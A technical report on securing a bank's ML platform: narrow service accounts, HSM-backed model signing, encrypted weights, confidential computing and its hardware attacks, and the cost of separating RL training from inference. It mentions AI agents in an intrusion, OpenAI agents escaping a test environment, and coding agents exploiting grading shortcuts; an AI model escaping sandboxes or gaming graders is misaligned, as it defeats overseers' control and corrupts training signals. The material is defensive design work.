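Short-lived credentials give less protection when a training job runs for weeks, because the job keeps renewing its token and an intruder inside it has access for as long as it runs. A bank can reduce this risk by ending the job's access to the data set once the job has made its own copy, although the intruder could still read that copy. An endpoint needs the model file only when it starts, but a busy service may start new copies of the endpoint at any hour, so its access to the file usually has to remain open.

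### Evidence that narrower accounts work

AWS and Google Cloud explain why these controls should limit an intruder, but their guides give no figures on how often the controls have done so. The earlier risk calculation can't supply those figures because its probabilities were invented. The Hugging Face intrusion is some evidence that the controls work, since the narrow permissions of a node's credentials blocked one of the agents' routes.

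*Mitigating the Risk of Default Service Accounts in Google Cloud* (Roddie-Fonseca) cites a 2025 Google threat report which found that attackers increasingly use over-privileged service accounts for lateral movement. Tafani-Dereeper (2024) examined the configurations of thousands of Google virtual machines, focusing on default accounts. Such a survey can show how many machines are exposed, but not how much damage narrower accounts would prevent. Researchers could measure that by staging the same attacks on a platform before and after splitting its accounts.

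Automated tools can help narrow permissions. Google Cloud identifies permissions an account hasn't used and recommends removing them. It also provides a simulator that lets administrators check the effect of a change before making it. Both tools suit a training job that does the same work every week. But because the recommendations are based on use, a job that runs once a year might lose permissions it needs, and a notebook that deploys models every day would keep the right to do so even if it shouldn't.

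### The cost of managing many accounts

The main objection to separate accounts is that somebody has to manage them. If the bank has ten models, each with four components, and runs them in development, testing and production, it needs 10 × 4 × 3 = 120 accounts. Google Cloud acknowledges that accounts tend to gain permissions as developers add features, and that people forget to remove old permissions. With 120 accounts, nobody is likely to review each one often.

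A service account shared by several programs must have every permission that any of them needs, and it accumulates more as their needs diverge. When one program is retired, administrators may not know which permissions they can remove. Google Cloud logs record the service account but not the application, so investigators also can't easily tell which program took an action. A neglected account is less dangerous if it serves one training job rather than the whole platform.

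Much of the work of managing separate accounts can be routine. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Role Manager* describes a tool that creates roles for common ML jobs, and a bank could use one template for all its training jobs. Google Cloud recommends including the application's name in each account's name and disabling the account when the application is shut down. It also advises waiting before deleting the account, because a new account with the same name doesn't inherit the old one's permissions.

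There are also technical limits on the number of accounts and roles. On GKE, having more than 3,000 Kubernetes service accounts in a cluster can cause memory problems that shut down the metadata server on a node, leaving programs there unable to get new tokens. AWS reminds customers to check its limits before creating a role for every user, and suggests a shared role for a team working on the same project.

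The bank could therefore let several training jobs share an account if they use the same data and write to the same place. Its logs would lose some detail, but an intruder in one job would gain little from the others. The release job and the endpoint shouldn't use that account, because a single extra permission there could expose live customer data or let the intruder deploy a model.

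## Hardware security modules, signed models and encrypted weights

A service account limits who may change a model file, but someone with a stolen token can still change it. A signature lets an endpoint check the file for such changes. Encryption makes a stolen copy unreadable without the key. Both controls depend on a few small keys, which an organisation can keep in a hardware security module (HSM).

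### What an HSM does

A hardware security module (HSM) uses keys without releasing them. A program sends it data, and the HSM returns a signature or a decrypted value. Cloud providers usually offer HSMs through a key-management service (KMS), which checks each request against an access policy. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, explains that a program then needs authorisation under the policy instead of the key itself.

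The main uses of an HSM in an ML platform are signing approved models, encrypting the smaller keys that protect weights, and holding the root key behind the certificates that components use to identify themselves.

The root key might sign only one certificate a year, for an issuing service that signs the short-lived certificates for individual jobs. The bank can keep the root HSM disconnected the rest of the time. If an intruder takes over the issuing service, the bank revokes that service's certificate and signs a new one, without installing a new root certificate on every machine.

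The issuing service's own key should also be in an HSM. If Hugging Face's stolen signing key had been in one, the agents would have needed continued access to a program allowed to request signatures.

Buyers often look for certification under the US government's standard for cryptographic devices. NIST scheduled certificates under the older version, FIPS 140-2, to move to a historical list after 21 September 2026, and let agencies use those devices in new systems only until then. Certification does not cover the customer's decisions about who may use the device.

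### Encrypting a one-terabyte checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, and a large one can take up a terabyte. Envelope encryption protects it without sending the whole file through the HSM:

1. The host creates a random 32-byte data key and encrypts the checkpoint with it.
2. The HSM encrypts, or wraps, the data key with a master key that never leaves the device.
3. The host stores the wrapped key beside the encrypted checkpoint and erases the readable data key.
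4. To load the model later, an authorised program sends the wrapped key to the HSM and gets the data key back.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that one processor core can encrypt about 13.9 gigabytes a second. At that speed, encrypting a terabyte takes about 72 seconds, while just sending it to an HSM over a 10-gigabit connection would take more than 13 minutes.

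The difference is larger when the bank changes its master key. With 200 checkpoints, the HSM rewraps 200 × 32 = 6,400 bytes of data keys, and the host doesn't have to re-encrypt the 200 terabytes of weights. But rewrapping doesn't help if a thief already has a data key. The bank then has to re-encrypt that checkpoint under a new data key, and it can't protect any copy the thief has already taken.

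Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that model weights can exceed the amount of data a cipher can safely encrypt under one key. AES-GCM, a common method, encrypts at most about 68.7 gigabytes per operation, so the host must split a terabyte of weights into at least 15 pieces. Each piece needs a different starting value, because reusing one can expose the contents. Giving every checkpoint its own data key also limits the damage if one key leaks.

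Separate keys can help separate training from inference. The bank could let the endpoint unwrap only its own model's key and give storage administrators no unwrapping rights. An intruder with read access to every storage bucket could then copy the files but not decrypt them, unless they also had access to the KMS.

The weak point is the right to edit the KMS policy, because an intruder who takes over the cloud administrator's account can grant themselves decryption rights. Running the KMS on the model owner's own machine avoids this, but the owner then has to build and secure it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging every decryption. For especially risky models, they suggest considering keeping the KMS offline until someone needs it, which wouldn't suit a busy endpoint.

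### From release job to endpoint

Signing begins with a hash, or digest, of the model file. On the example platform, the approval system copies a candidate model to storage that the training job can't change, then hashes and tests the copy. A person then approves the hash together with the test results.

The release job sends the approved hash to the HSM and attaches the resulting signature to the model. Before loading the model, the endpoint recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the release job's public key. If verification fails, the endpoint should reject the model, keep the previous one running and alert someone.

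The hash must cover every file the endpoint uses, including settings and any Python code. The endpoint must also load the copy it checked, or an intruder could swap the file between the check and the load. NVIDIA's container software had a similar flaw in 2024.

A model's signature remains valid after the bank replaces the model, so an intruder could restore an earlier version with a known weakness unless the endpoint also checks which version it should be running.

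Organisations no longer have to invent their own format for model signatures. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced software that signs and verifies models of any size or format. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) turned the software's signature format into a specification called OpenSSF Model Signing. The specification works with ordinary key pairs, certificates or Sigstore, a system that links signatures to login identities.

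In the command given in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user specifies whose signature they expect. This matters because an intruder may be able to produce a valid signature under their own name. An endpoint should accept only models signed with the release job's identity.

Large model catalogues have started to adopt the specification. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes the specification's integration into Google's Kaggle. These signatures help only customers whose software checks them. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, approved separate guidance, *Signing ML Artifacts*, in September 2025.

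The signing software accepts any format, including pickle, so the endpoint still has to enforce design C's restriction to code-free formats such as SafeTensors and reject extra Python files. If a model exists only as a pickle file, the bank can convert it in a disposable virtual machine with no credentials or network access. The approval system should then hash and test the converted version.

Converting the file removes its code but leaves any poisoned weights unchanged. A file without code can still exploit a bug in the program that reads it, so that program should be small and the bank should patch it quickly.

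### How Adobe's HSM protected the key but not the signature

An HSM stops an intruder from copying a key, but it can't detect when an authorised request is malicious. In 2012, for example, Adobe found two malicious programs with valid Adobe signatures.

The intruders had first broken into another Adobe machine and then moved to a build server, which prepared software for release. From there they requested signatures the same way Adobe did for genuine software, according to The Next Web (2012). According to Adobe's statement, quoted in SANS Internet Storm Center's *Adobe certification revocation for October 4th*, the key never left the HSM. The build server's only permission in the certificate system was to request signatures, which was enough for the intruders to obtain them.

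iTnews' *Hackers raid Adobe, compromise certificate to sign malware* reports that the server did not meet Adobe's own configuration standards and that the company had missed this. Better configuration might have kept the intruders out. A stronger signing process would have protected Adobe even after they got in, by refusing to sign files that nobody had approved.

The same attack would work on an ML platform if the training job could request signatures. An intruder in that job could submit a poisoned model and receive a valid signature for it. Only the release job should be able to request signatures, and the HSM or the service in front of it should accept only hashes that the approval system has recorded.

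A second approver protects against an intruder in the release job. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of such an intrusion is 1% and that the approver would wrongly accept one bad model in ten. If the two failures are independent, the yearly chance of a signed bad model falls from 1% to 0.1%. If the approver relies on test results from the release job, the failures aren't independent, and the chance could remain close to 1%.

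A rate limit works better against bulk decryption than against malicious signing, where one poisoned model may be enough to cause harm. If each account can unwrap the keys of only three different checkpoints a day, an intruder with one account needs 67 days to unlock all 200. The limit should count different checkpoints rather than requests, so a busy service can still start many copies of the same endpoint.

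### Keys released only to approved software

The endpoint has to decrypt the model before using it. Normally, anyone who controls the host machine can then read the weights from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the endpoint in a virtual machine whose memory the host can't read.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's technology for protecting virtual machines from their host, explains that data is readable inside the processor but encrypted in main memory, with a separate key for each virtual machine. The processor also uses a table of which virtual machine owns each area of memory, so the host can't secretly substitute one area for another. Intel's equivalent is TDX, and recent NVIDIA GPUs can extend the protection to GPU work.

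The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed report that identifies the software running in the protected environment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a KMS can use it to release a model's key:

1. The endpoint creates a temporary pair of keys and includes the public one in its attestation.
2. It sends the attestation and the wrapped data key to the KMS.
3. The KMS checks the processor's signature and compares the software with an approved list.
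4. The KMS unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the endpoint's public key and sends it back.

This adds a condition that a stolen service account alone can't meet. An intruder in the training job might obtain the endpoint's token, but the KMS would still not release the key because the training job runs different software. RAND's two highest security levels call for confidential computing to protect weights.

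Attestation confirms that the endpoint is running approved software, but not that the software is safe. If the bank finds a flaw in an old version of the endpoint, it must remove that version from the approved list, or an intruder could start it and steal the key. Malicious code added in the build system would also become part of the approved version. A second team can guard against this by building the same source code independently and comparing the results.

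The bank must also deal with the copy of the weights left on the training side, because confidential inference does little to protect a model if an unencrypted checkpoint remains in a training bucket.

### The effect on GPU performance

The overhead of confidential computing depends heavily on the software and the workload. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two language models on a rented GPU. Asad and Grunseid tested newer B200 GPUs with several models and software versions.

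| Test | Set-up | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Mistral-7B | one H100 | 15.0% less throughput |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B | one H100 | 17.5% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid, Qwen3-8B | one B200, standard software | 34–39% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid, Qwen2.5-72B | one B200, modified software | median 1.2%, worst case 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, MiniMax-M2.7 | four or eight B200s, tuned software | about 1.5% or 3% less throughput |
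| Asad and Grunseid, training | eight B200s | steps 11–13% longer, or 24% with a lower-precision number format |

Wang and colleagues report their throughput losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the confidential result. Those larger figures are useful for planning because they equal the extra capacity needed to restore the original throughput. Users also waited 22% to 28% longer for the first part of an answer.

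*The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that GPU arithmetic ran at almost the same speed with and without confidential mode, and traced the slowdown to the connection between the protected virtual machine and the GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured about 12 extra microseconds each time the processor gave the GPU a piece of work. In one test, the processor did this about 185 times for each step of a model's answer. That would add about 2.2 milliseconds per step, close to the 2.28 milliseconds they measured.

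Software can avoid much of this by grouping the instructions. The larger losses on standard software came mainly from the GPU waiting while each new token returned to the processor. A software change let the GPU keep working during that time. Traffic between GPUs is harder to speed up because the GPUs have to encrypt it. On eight GPUs, the loss was about 14% for short answers and about 1% for long ones.

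Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai and did not test whether the protection held. Wang and colleagues had Secure Boot turned off, so their results don't show the overhead of a fully secured system.

### Attacks on the protected environment

Confidential computing is supposed to protect a customer's workload even if the customer doesn't trust the host. Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly defeated this protection with cheap devices placed between a server's memory and its motherboard.

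Battering RAM, an attack published in 2025, affected servers with the older DDR4 memory. It required access to the motherboard, which an attacker might get through a data centre's maintenance staff. KU Leuven (2025), where some of the researchers work, said the attack could leave no trace. Schneier notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail extended this kind of attack to DDR5, the type in newer servers.

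In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for less than $1,000 and used it to extract an Intel attestation key, which let them sign false reports. They could then run GPU work without protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation checks. A key management service that accepted such a report would release a model's key to an unprotected machine.

In *DDRop* (September 2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues reduced the cost of parts for the attack device to $159. Their attack makes a server use old data as if it were current. After one short visit to install the device, an attacker who also controls the host's software can forge Intel TDX attestations without returning.

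Software updates are unlikely to solve the underlying problem. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that TEE.fail and Battering RAM both exploit the fact that memory encryption in current server processors always produces the same encrypted value for the same data at the same address. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change this with an update to existing processors. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside what their products are meant to stop.

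Customers can instead check who runs the machine. Sakurai proposes that each organisation sign the unique identifiers of its own processors, so a KMS can reject a genuine processor in an attacker's hands. The check took less than 10 milliseconds. It relies on the organisation to secure its buildings and supply chain, so it doesn't protect against a technician with access to the right server.

Other attacks need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes how an attacker who controls an AMD host's software can read or change protected memory, or forge attestations. *SKYFALL* shows another way for privileged software to recover data from AMD's confidential virtual machines, and *TDXRay* (2026) describes an attack on Intel TDX from a malicious host. These attacks are more worrying for cloud customers than physical ones, because a remote intruder who takes over the host could use them too.

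Researchers have also shown that an attacker can divert a customer's connection from a protected machine to a compromised one after the customer has checked that the protected machine is genuine (SC Media, *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, 2026). They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion.

Confidential computing is still worthwhile as an extra barrier, because an intruder who escapes from a training container must also defeat the memory protection to read a neighbouring endpoint's weights. But a bank shouldn't use it to justify running untrusted training jobs on its production machines.

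### Threats that remain

None of these controls protects the weights from an intruder inside the inference server. Someone who exploits a flaw in the server runs code inside the protected environment, where the model is already decrypted. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that the weights stay in GPU memory for as long as the service runs. Limits on outgoing data can slow the theft, and quick patching can make the intrusion less likely.

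Insiders with approval rights are another risk, because two of them working together can sign a poisoned model that the endpoint will accept. Even an honest approver may approve a model that behaves normally in tests and fails only on particular payments. Keeping the signed hash and the test results at least lets investigators identify what each person approved.

The code that checks signatures and attestations can also have bugs. Several vLLM flaws let a model run code despite settings meant to prevent it, and a KMS that checks an attestation incorrectly could release keys to an intruder's software. The bank should therefore test that its endpoint refuses the wrong models as well as loading the right ones, by regularly giving it an altered model, an old version and a model signed by the wrong identity.

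## What separation costs, and why reinforcement learning makes it harder

Using separate machines for training and inference costs money even without reinforcement learning. Approving and signing each model works well if the model changes once a week, but in reinforcement learning, training machines send new weights to inference machines throughout the run, sometimes every few minutes. An organisation that separates the two sides has to pay for these transfers and any checks on them.

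### The case for sharing

GPUs are expensive, and an endpoint needs enough of them for its busiest hour. Suppose the bank's endpoint needs ten GPUs at midday but uses four on average. The average of six left idle could run training jobs, which can usually wait, but only if training is allowed on the endpoint's machines. Conciatore and colleagues, whose Swiss supercomputing centre runs both kinds of work, describe a distinct problem with long-running inference, which is that high-end nodes sit idle in quiet periods. Training doesn't keep GPUs fully busy either. In *MaLV-OS*, Bitchebe and Balmau (2025) measured GPU use of 18% to 62% during three training tasks on eight GPUs.

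Separation can also duplicate work if both systems have to do the same job. The Swiss centre decided against running fine-tuning under both Slurm and Kubernetes because its engineers would have had to debug GPU communication and manage access to data sets twice. Instead, it kept the training itself on Slurm and inference on Kubernetes. Avoiding duplication can therefore be a reason to separate the two.

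The strongest argument for sharing is that some training methods can't work without inference.

### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning for a language model repeats four steps:

1. The generating machines give the model a batch of tasks, and it makes one or more attempts at each. These attempts are called rollouts. In a coding task, the model may edit files, run programs and read the results over many turns, usually inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted code.
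2. A scorer gives each rollout a reward. The scorer can be another model or an ordinary program. In the system that Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AREAL*, describe, it extracts the model's code and runs tests on it.
3. The trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.
4. The system sends the new weights to the generating machines, which start the next batch.

The last step sends a model from training to inference without a release job or an approver. Fu and colleagues trained their smallest model for 250 steps in 14.8 hours. If a person had spent ten minutes approving each update, the approvals alone would have taken almost 42 hours.

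### The same GPUs or separate ones

A colocated system uses the same GPUs to generate rollouts and to train, one after the other. Moving the weights is quick, but training can't start until the longest rollout finishes, which leaves many GPUs idle. A split system has separate GPUs for each task, so both can run at once, but the weights have to cross a network and the trainer learns from rollouts generated with slightly older weights.

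In *HybridFlow*, Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) cite a system that separates training from inference, where moving a 70-billion-parameter model took up to 36.4% of the time in each round. They also ran their own tests on up to 128 NVIDIA A100 GPUs, varying the placement of the model in training and the three models that help evaluate its answers. Keeping all four together was fastest on 16 to 64 GPUs. Spreading them out was faster for some models on 96 or 128 GPUs, but even then the model in training generated its answers on the GPUs that trained it.

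Later systems moved generation to separate GPUs. Fu and colleagues used three quarters of their GPUs for it. *Relax* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compared split and colocated modes of one system. *MOLT* (2026) and *DORA* (2026) tested other ways to stop GPUs from waiting.

| System | GPUs | Compared with | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, 1.5 billion parameters | 128 H800s | generation and training in turn | 2.3 times (14.8 hours instead of 33.6) |
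| Fu and colleagues, 32 billion parameters | 384 H800s | generation and training in turn | 1.5 times (31.1 hours instead of 46.4) |
| Zhang and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | 16 H800s | colocated mode | 1.76 times |
| *MOLT*, 1.5 billion parameters | 16 | generation and training in turn | 2.4 times (68.6 hours instead of 164.8) |
| *DORA* | 64 | colocated system that resumes unfinished rollouts after an update | 1.17 times (23,327 tokens a second) |

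The developers measured their own systems, using different models and baselines, so the rows can't be used to rank the systems. But much of the gain seems to come from removing the wait rather than from using separate GPUs. The advantage of Zhang and colleagues' system over colocation fell to 1.12 times when the trainer could use only rollouts from the current weights. *DORA*'s small lead was over a colocated system that had already removed much of the waiting. *RollArt* (2025) reports a total gain of 2.65 to 4.58 times, but overlapping generation with training contributed a factor of only 1.31 to 1.47.

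Efficiency is therefore a reasonable argument for colocation on a small cluster, but on a large one the faster design often already runs training and inference on separate machines.

### A split made for speed

Separate GPUs don't by themselves create a security boundary. Zhang and colleagues run each part of their system as an independent service so that a crash in one doesn't bring down the others. This is useful for reliability, but it isn't enough for security, because an intruder in one service will try to get into the others.

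Training and generation often share a control system. *HybridFlow*, *Relax* and *LoongSage* (2026) all use Ray, the library whose job interface had no login in the ShadowRay attacks. An intruder who could submit jobs to such a cluster might be able to run code on both the training and the generating GPUs.

Fast weight transfers can also bypass the software that would check them. *fabric-lib* (2025) describes updating a trillion-parameter model in 1.3 seconds by sending weights from 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs. The trainer writes directly into the inference machines' memory, and their software does not detect the transfer. An intruder who took over the trainer could replace the running model in the same way.

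Some organisations use the same inference software for rollouts and for customers. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one software library that serves both, with a trainer on separate GPUs and a fast connection between the two sides. A flaw in shared software can affect both uses, but they don't have to share machines or accounts.

The two halves can even belong to different companies. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor had Fireworks AI run the generating side for the Composer 2 coding model and passed changes to the weights through a shared storage bucket at each step. Write access to such a bucket is as sensitive as write access to a model registry, because an intruder could use it to change the generating model unless the receiver checks each update.

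### The cost of checking every update

Suppose a system trains a 70-billion-parameter model and stores each parameter in two bytes. Every update is then 140 GB. An ideal 400-gigabit link carries 50 GB a second. The receiver can detect changes by hashing the weights and comparing the result with a value that the trainer has signed. If one hasher processes 5 GB a second and each training step takes 120 seconds, the costs are:

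| Task | Time | Share of a 120-second step |
|---|---|---|
| send 140 GB over the link | 2.8 seconds | 2.3% |
| hash it with one hasher | 28 seconds | 23.3% |
| hash it with 16 in parallel | 1.75 seconds | 1.5% |

Each of the 16 hashers hashes one piece of the model, and the trainer signs a short list of the 16 hashes. The check is practical in parallel, but a single hasher would make each step almost a quarter longer if everything waited for it.

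Real updates take longer than the network transfer alone. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), the trainer sent about 260 GB after each step. The transfer needed about 0.7 seconds per receiving machine, but a full update took 15 to 18 seconds because the system also had to gather, convert and load the weights. Checking the weights with 16 hashers would add 3.25 seconds, or about 20%. The check adds proportionally more time to the fastest transfers. For a trillion parameters at one byte each, 16 hashers would take 12.5 seconds, almost ten times as long as the transfer in *fabric-lib*.

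The 120-second step is also only an example. Fu and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model averaged 31 minutes per step, so even one hasher, taking 13 seconds, would add less than 1% to each step. *MOLT*'s model was updated every 21 seconds on average, but it was much smaller. At two bytes per parameter, it would be 3 GB, which one hasher could hash in 0.6 seconds.

The receiver can sometimes keep working during the check. *When Shards Fly* (2026) distinguishes systems that overwrite the live weights from systems that can hold incoming weights separately. In the second kind, the receiver can check the new weights while it generates with the old ones. This takes extra memory and makes the rollouts slightly older. Fu and colleagues found that, with an adjusted training method, using rollouts up to eight steps old had little effect on the final model.

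Sending only the changed weights leaves much less data to check. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports updates up to about 100 times smaller with exactly the same training result. At that ratio, the 140 GB update becomes 1.4 GB, which one hasher can process in 0.28 seconds. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), the updates to a 14 GB model averaged about 108 MB. But a correct change applied to the wrong starting weights gives the wrong model, so each signed update should identify the version it changes, and the receiver should sometimes check the whole model.

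Checking the signature on every update protects the weights on their way from the trainer. It doesn't help if an intruder controls the trainer, because the trainer will sign any weights the intruder produces. The system can sign updates automatically inside the training loop, but a model still needs independent tests and approval before it is released to customers.

### The cost of virtual isolation

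gVisor slows a container's requests to the operating system but not its arithmetic. According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, the overhead is minimal for machine learning that mainly uses the processor, and high for programs that make many small network or file requests. Perot (2023), in *Running Stable Diffusion on GPU with gVisor*, argues that GPU work suffers little because most communication with the GPU goes through shared memory, where gVisor adds no overhead. Perot also warns that the driver and hardware, rather than gVisor, enforce isolation on the GPU itself.

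There are measurements of gVisor's overhead on other workloads. gVisor (2021) reports that at the Chinese company Ant, after engineers had worked on the slowest parts, 70% of applications had less than 1% overhead and another 25% had less than 3%. *Caging the Agents* (2026) measured gVisor around AI agents in healthcare and found that it added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer. Sequential file reads took 20% to 40% longer, which would matter more to a training job that constantly reads from disk.

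Small virtual machines take longer to start than containers. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which presents a competing product, reports start-up times of 0.57 seconds for an ordinary Docker container, 0.68 for gVisor, 1.9 for Kata Containers and 2.4 for Firecracker. Firecracker's extra 1.8 seconds would add about 0.6% to a five-minute rollout. *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026) explains that Firecracker also leaves out GPU support to save memory and start faster. So Firecracker can contain the code a model runs, but not a model that needs a GPU.

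A full virtual machine can access GPUs directly through passthrough. Bitchebe and Balmau compared training in such a machine with training on the same kind of hardware without virtualization, using up to eight V100s. Training in the virtual machine took 13% longer on average. The largest slowdown was 37%, for an image task on eight GPUs, because virtualization slowed the task's heavy data preparation on the CPU. They expected a larger gap on newer GPUs but didn't test any. Encrypting the virtual machine's memory would add the confidential-computing overhead described earlier.

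Several developers already run model-written code in small virtual machines. *Rufus-Air* (2026) gives every rollout its own Firecracker virtual machine and restores it from a prepared copy in seconds. *InfiX-V1* (2026) combines a similar machine for each task with network rules and isolated credentials. According to *Sandman* (2026), the developers of Kimi used Kubernetes for the K2 model's sandboxes and Firecracker for K3's. This is good evidence that the overhead is acceptable in large training runs, but not that the sandboxes withstand attack.

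### Training on users' requests

Some organisations want to train on what their users do, so their production data returns to training by design and no arrangement of accounts can keep it out entirely.

In design C, where only the endpoint could access customer data, the yearly chance of an intruder reaching that data was 3.0%. If the bank copies customers' requests into its ordinary training data, an intruder in the notebook or the training job can read them too, and the chance rises to 9.7%, the same as with one shared account. If the bank instead keeps the requests in a separate store that only the training job can read, the chance is 4.9%, the same as in design B. That figure applies only if notebook users cannot start unapproved training code.

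A separate export job should read the logs, remove names and credentials, and write the requests to the new store, so the training job never needs access to the endpoint or its logs. The export job may miss some names or credentials, so the bank should also delete the exported requests on a schedule.

Users can lose data, and they can also influence the weights. If a model learns from ratings, a group of users with no permissions on the platform could reward bad answers. Signatures can't detect this, because the trainer is working as intended. The bank would have to limit each user's influence and test the new model on examples that users can't change.

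Realistic practice tasks can replace some live data. Cursor trained Composer 2 in the same software environment as its deployed product, on tasks that reflected common uses. This preserves much of the realism of live data, but someone has to build and update the tasks.

### Where to draw the line

The strongest boundary should be around the code that the model runs, because nobody reviews that code beforehand and OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026. Each rollout should have its own small virtual machine, with no reusable credentials and no direct access to the trainer. The scorer should keep its answers outside that machine, since *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that coding agents found shortcuts that exposed grading information. This boundary adds relatively little expense, because most of the code doesn't need a GPU.

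The trainer and the generating machines can be less strictly separated, because both already hold the current weights and separating them does little to keep the model secret. They should still have different accounts, because the generating machines process output from the sandbox and may contain flaws that an attacker can exploit. The generating machines can return simple data. In *LoongSage*, they return lists of tokens, probabilities, masks and version numbers, which the trainer can check more easily than a file that might contain code. A colocated system loses much of this protection, but that may be acceptable if the sandbox is strong and the GPUs hold no customer data.

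The public service should be behind a second strong boundary, with its own machines and accounts. The trainer should never write directly to the service's memory. A release job should deliver only signed models that have passed tests, even if the training loop has produced hundreds of versions since the last release.

This arrangement still leaves GPUs idle. An organisation can recover some of that capacity by lending whole machines between training and inference instead of running both on them at once. The Swiss centre's supercomputer nodes have no disks, so each restart gives them a clean system, and its engineers can attach any of them to any Kubernetes cluster. A bank could restart some of its inference machines each night and lend them to training, then restart them again before morning. It shouldn't skip either restart to save time, because an intruder's program could then move with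 the machine.

Lending machines won't make use of the short gaps between requests, and it won't help a company that has only one GPU server. Such a company can still use separate accounts and run model-written code in a virtual machine. For a larger organisation, the checks at the public boundary take little time because they happen once per release. With one release a day, a single hasher would take 28 seconds a day to hash the 140 GB model.
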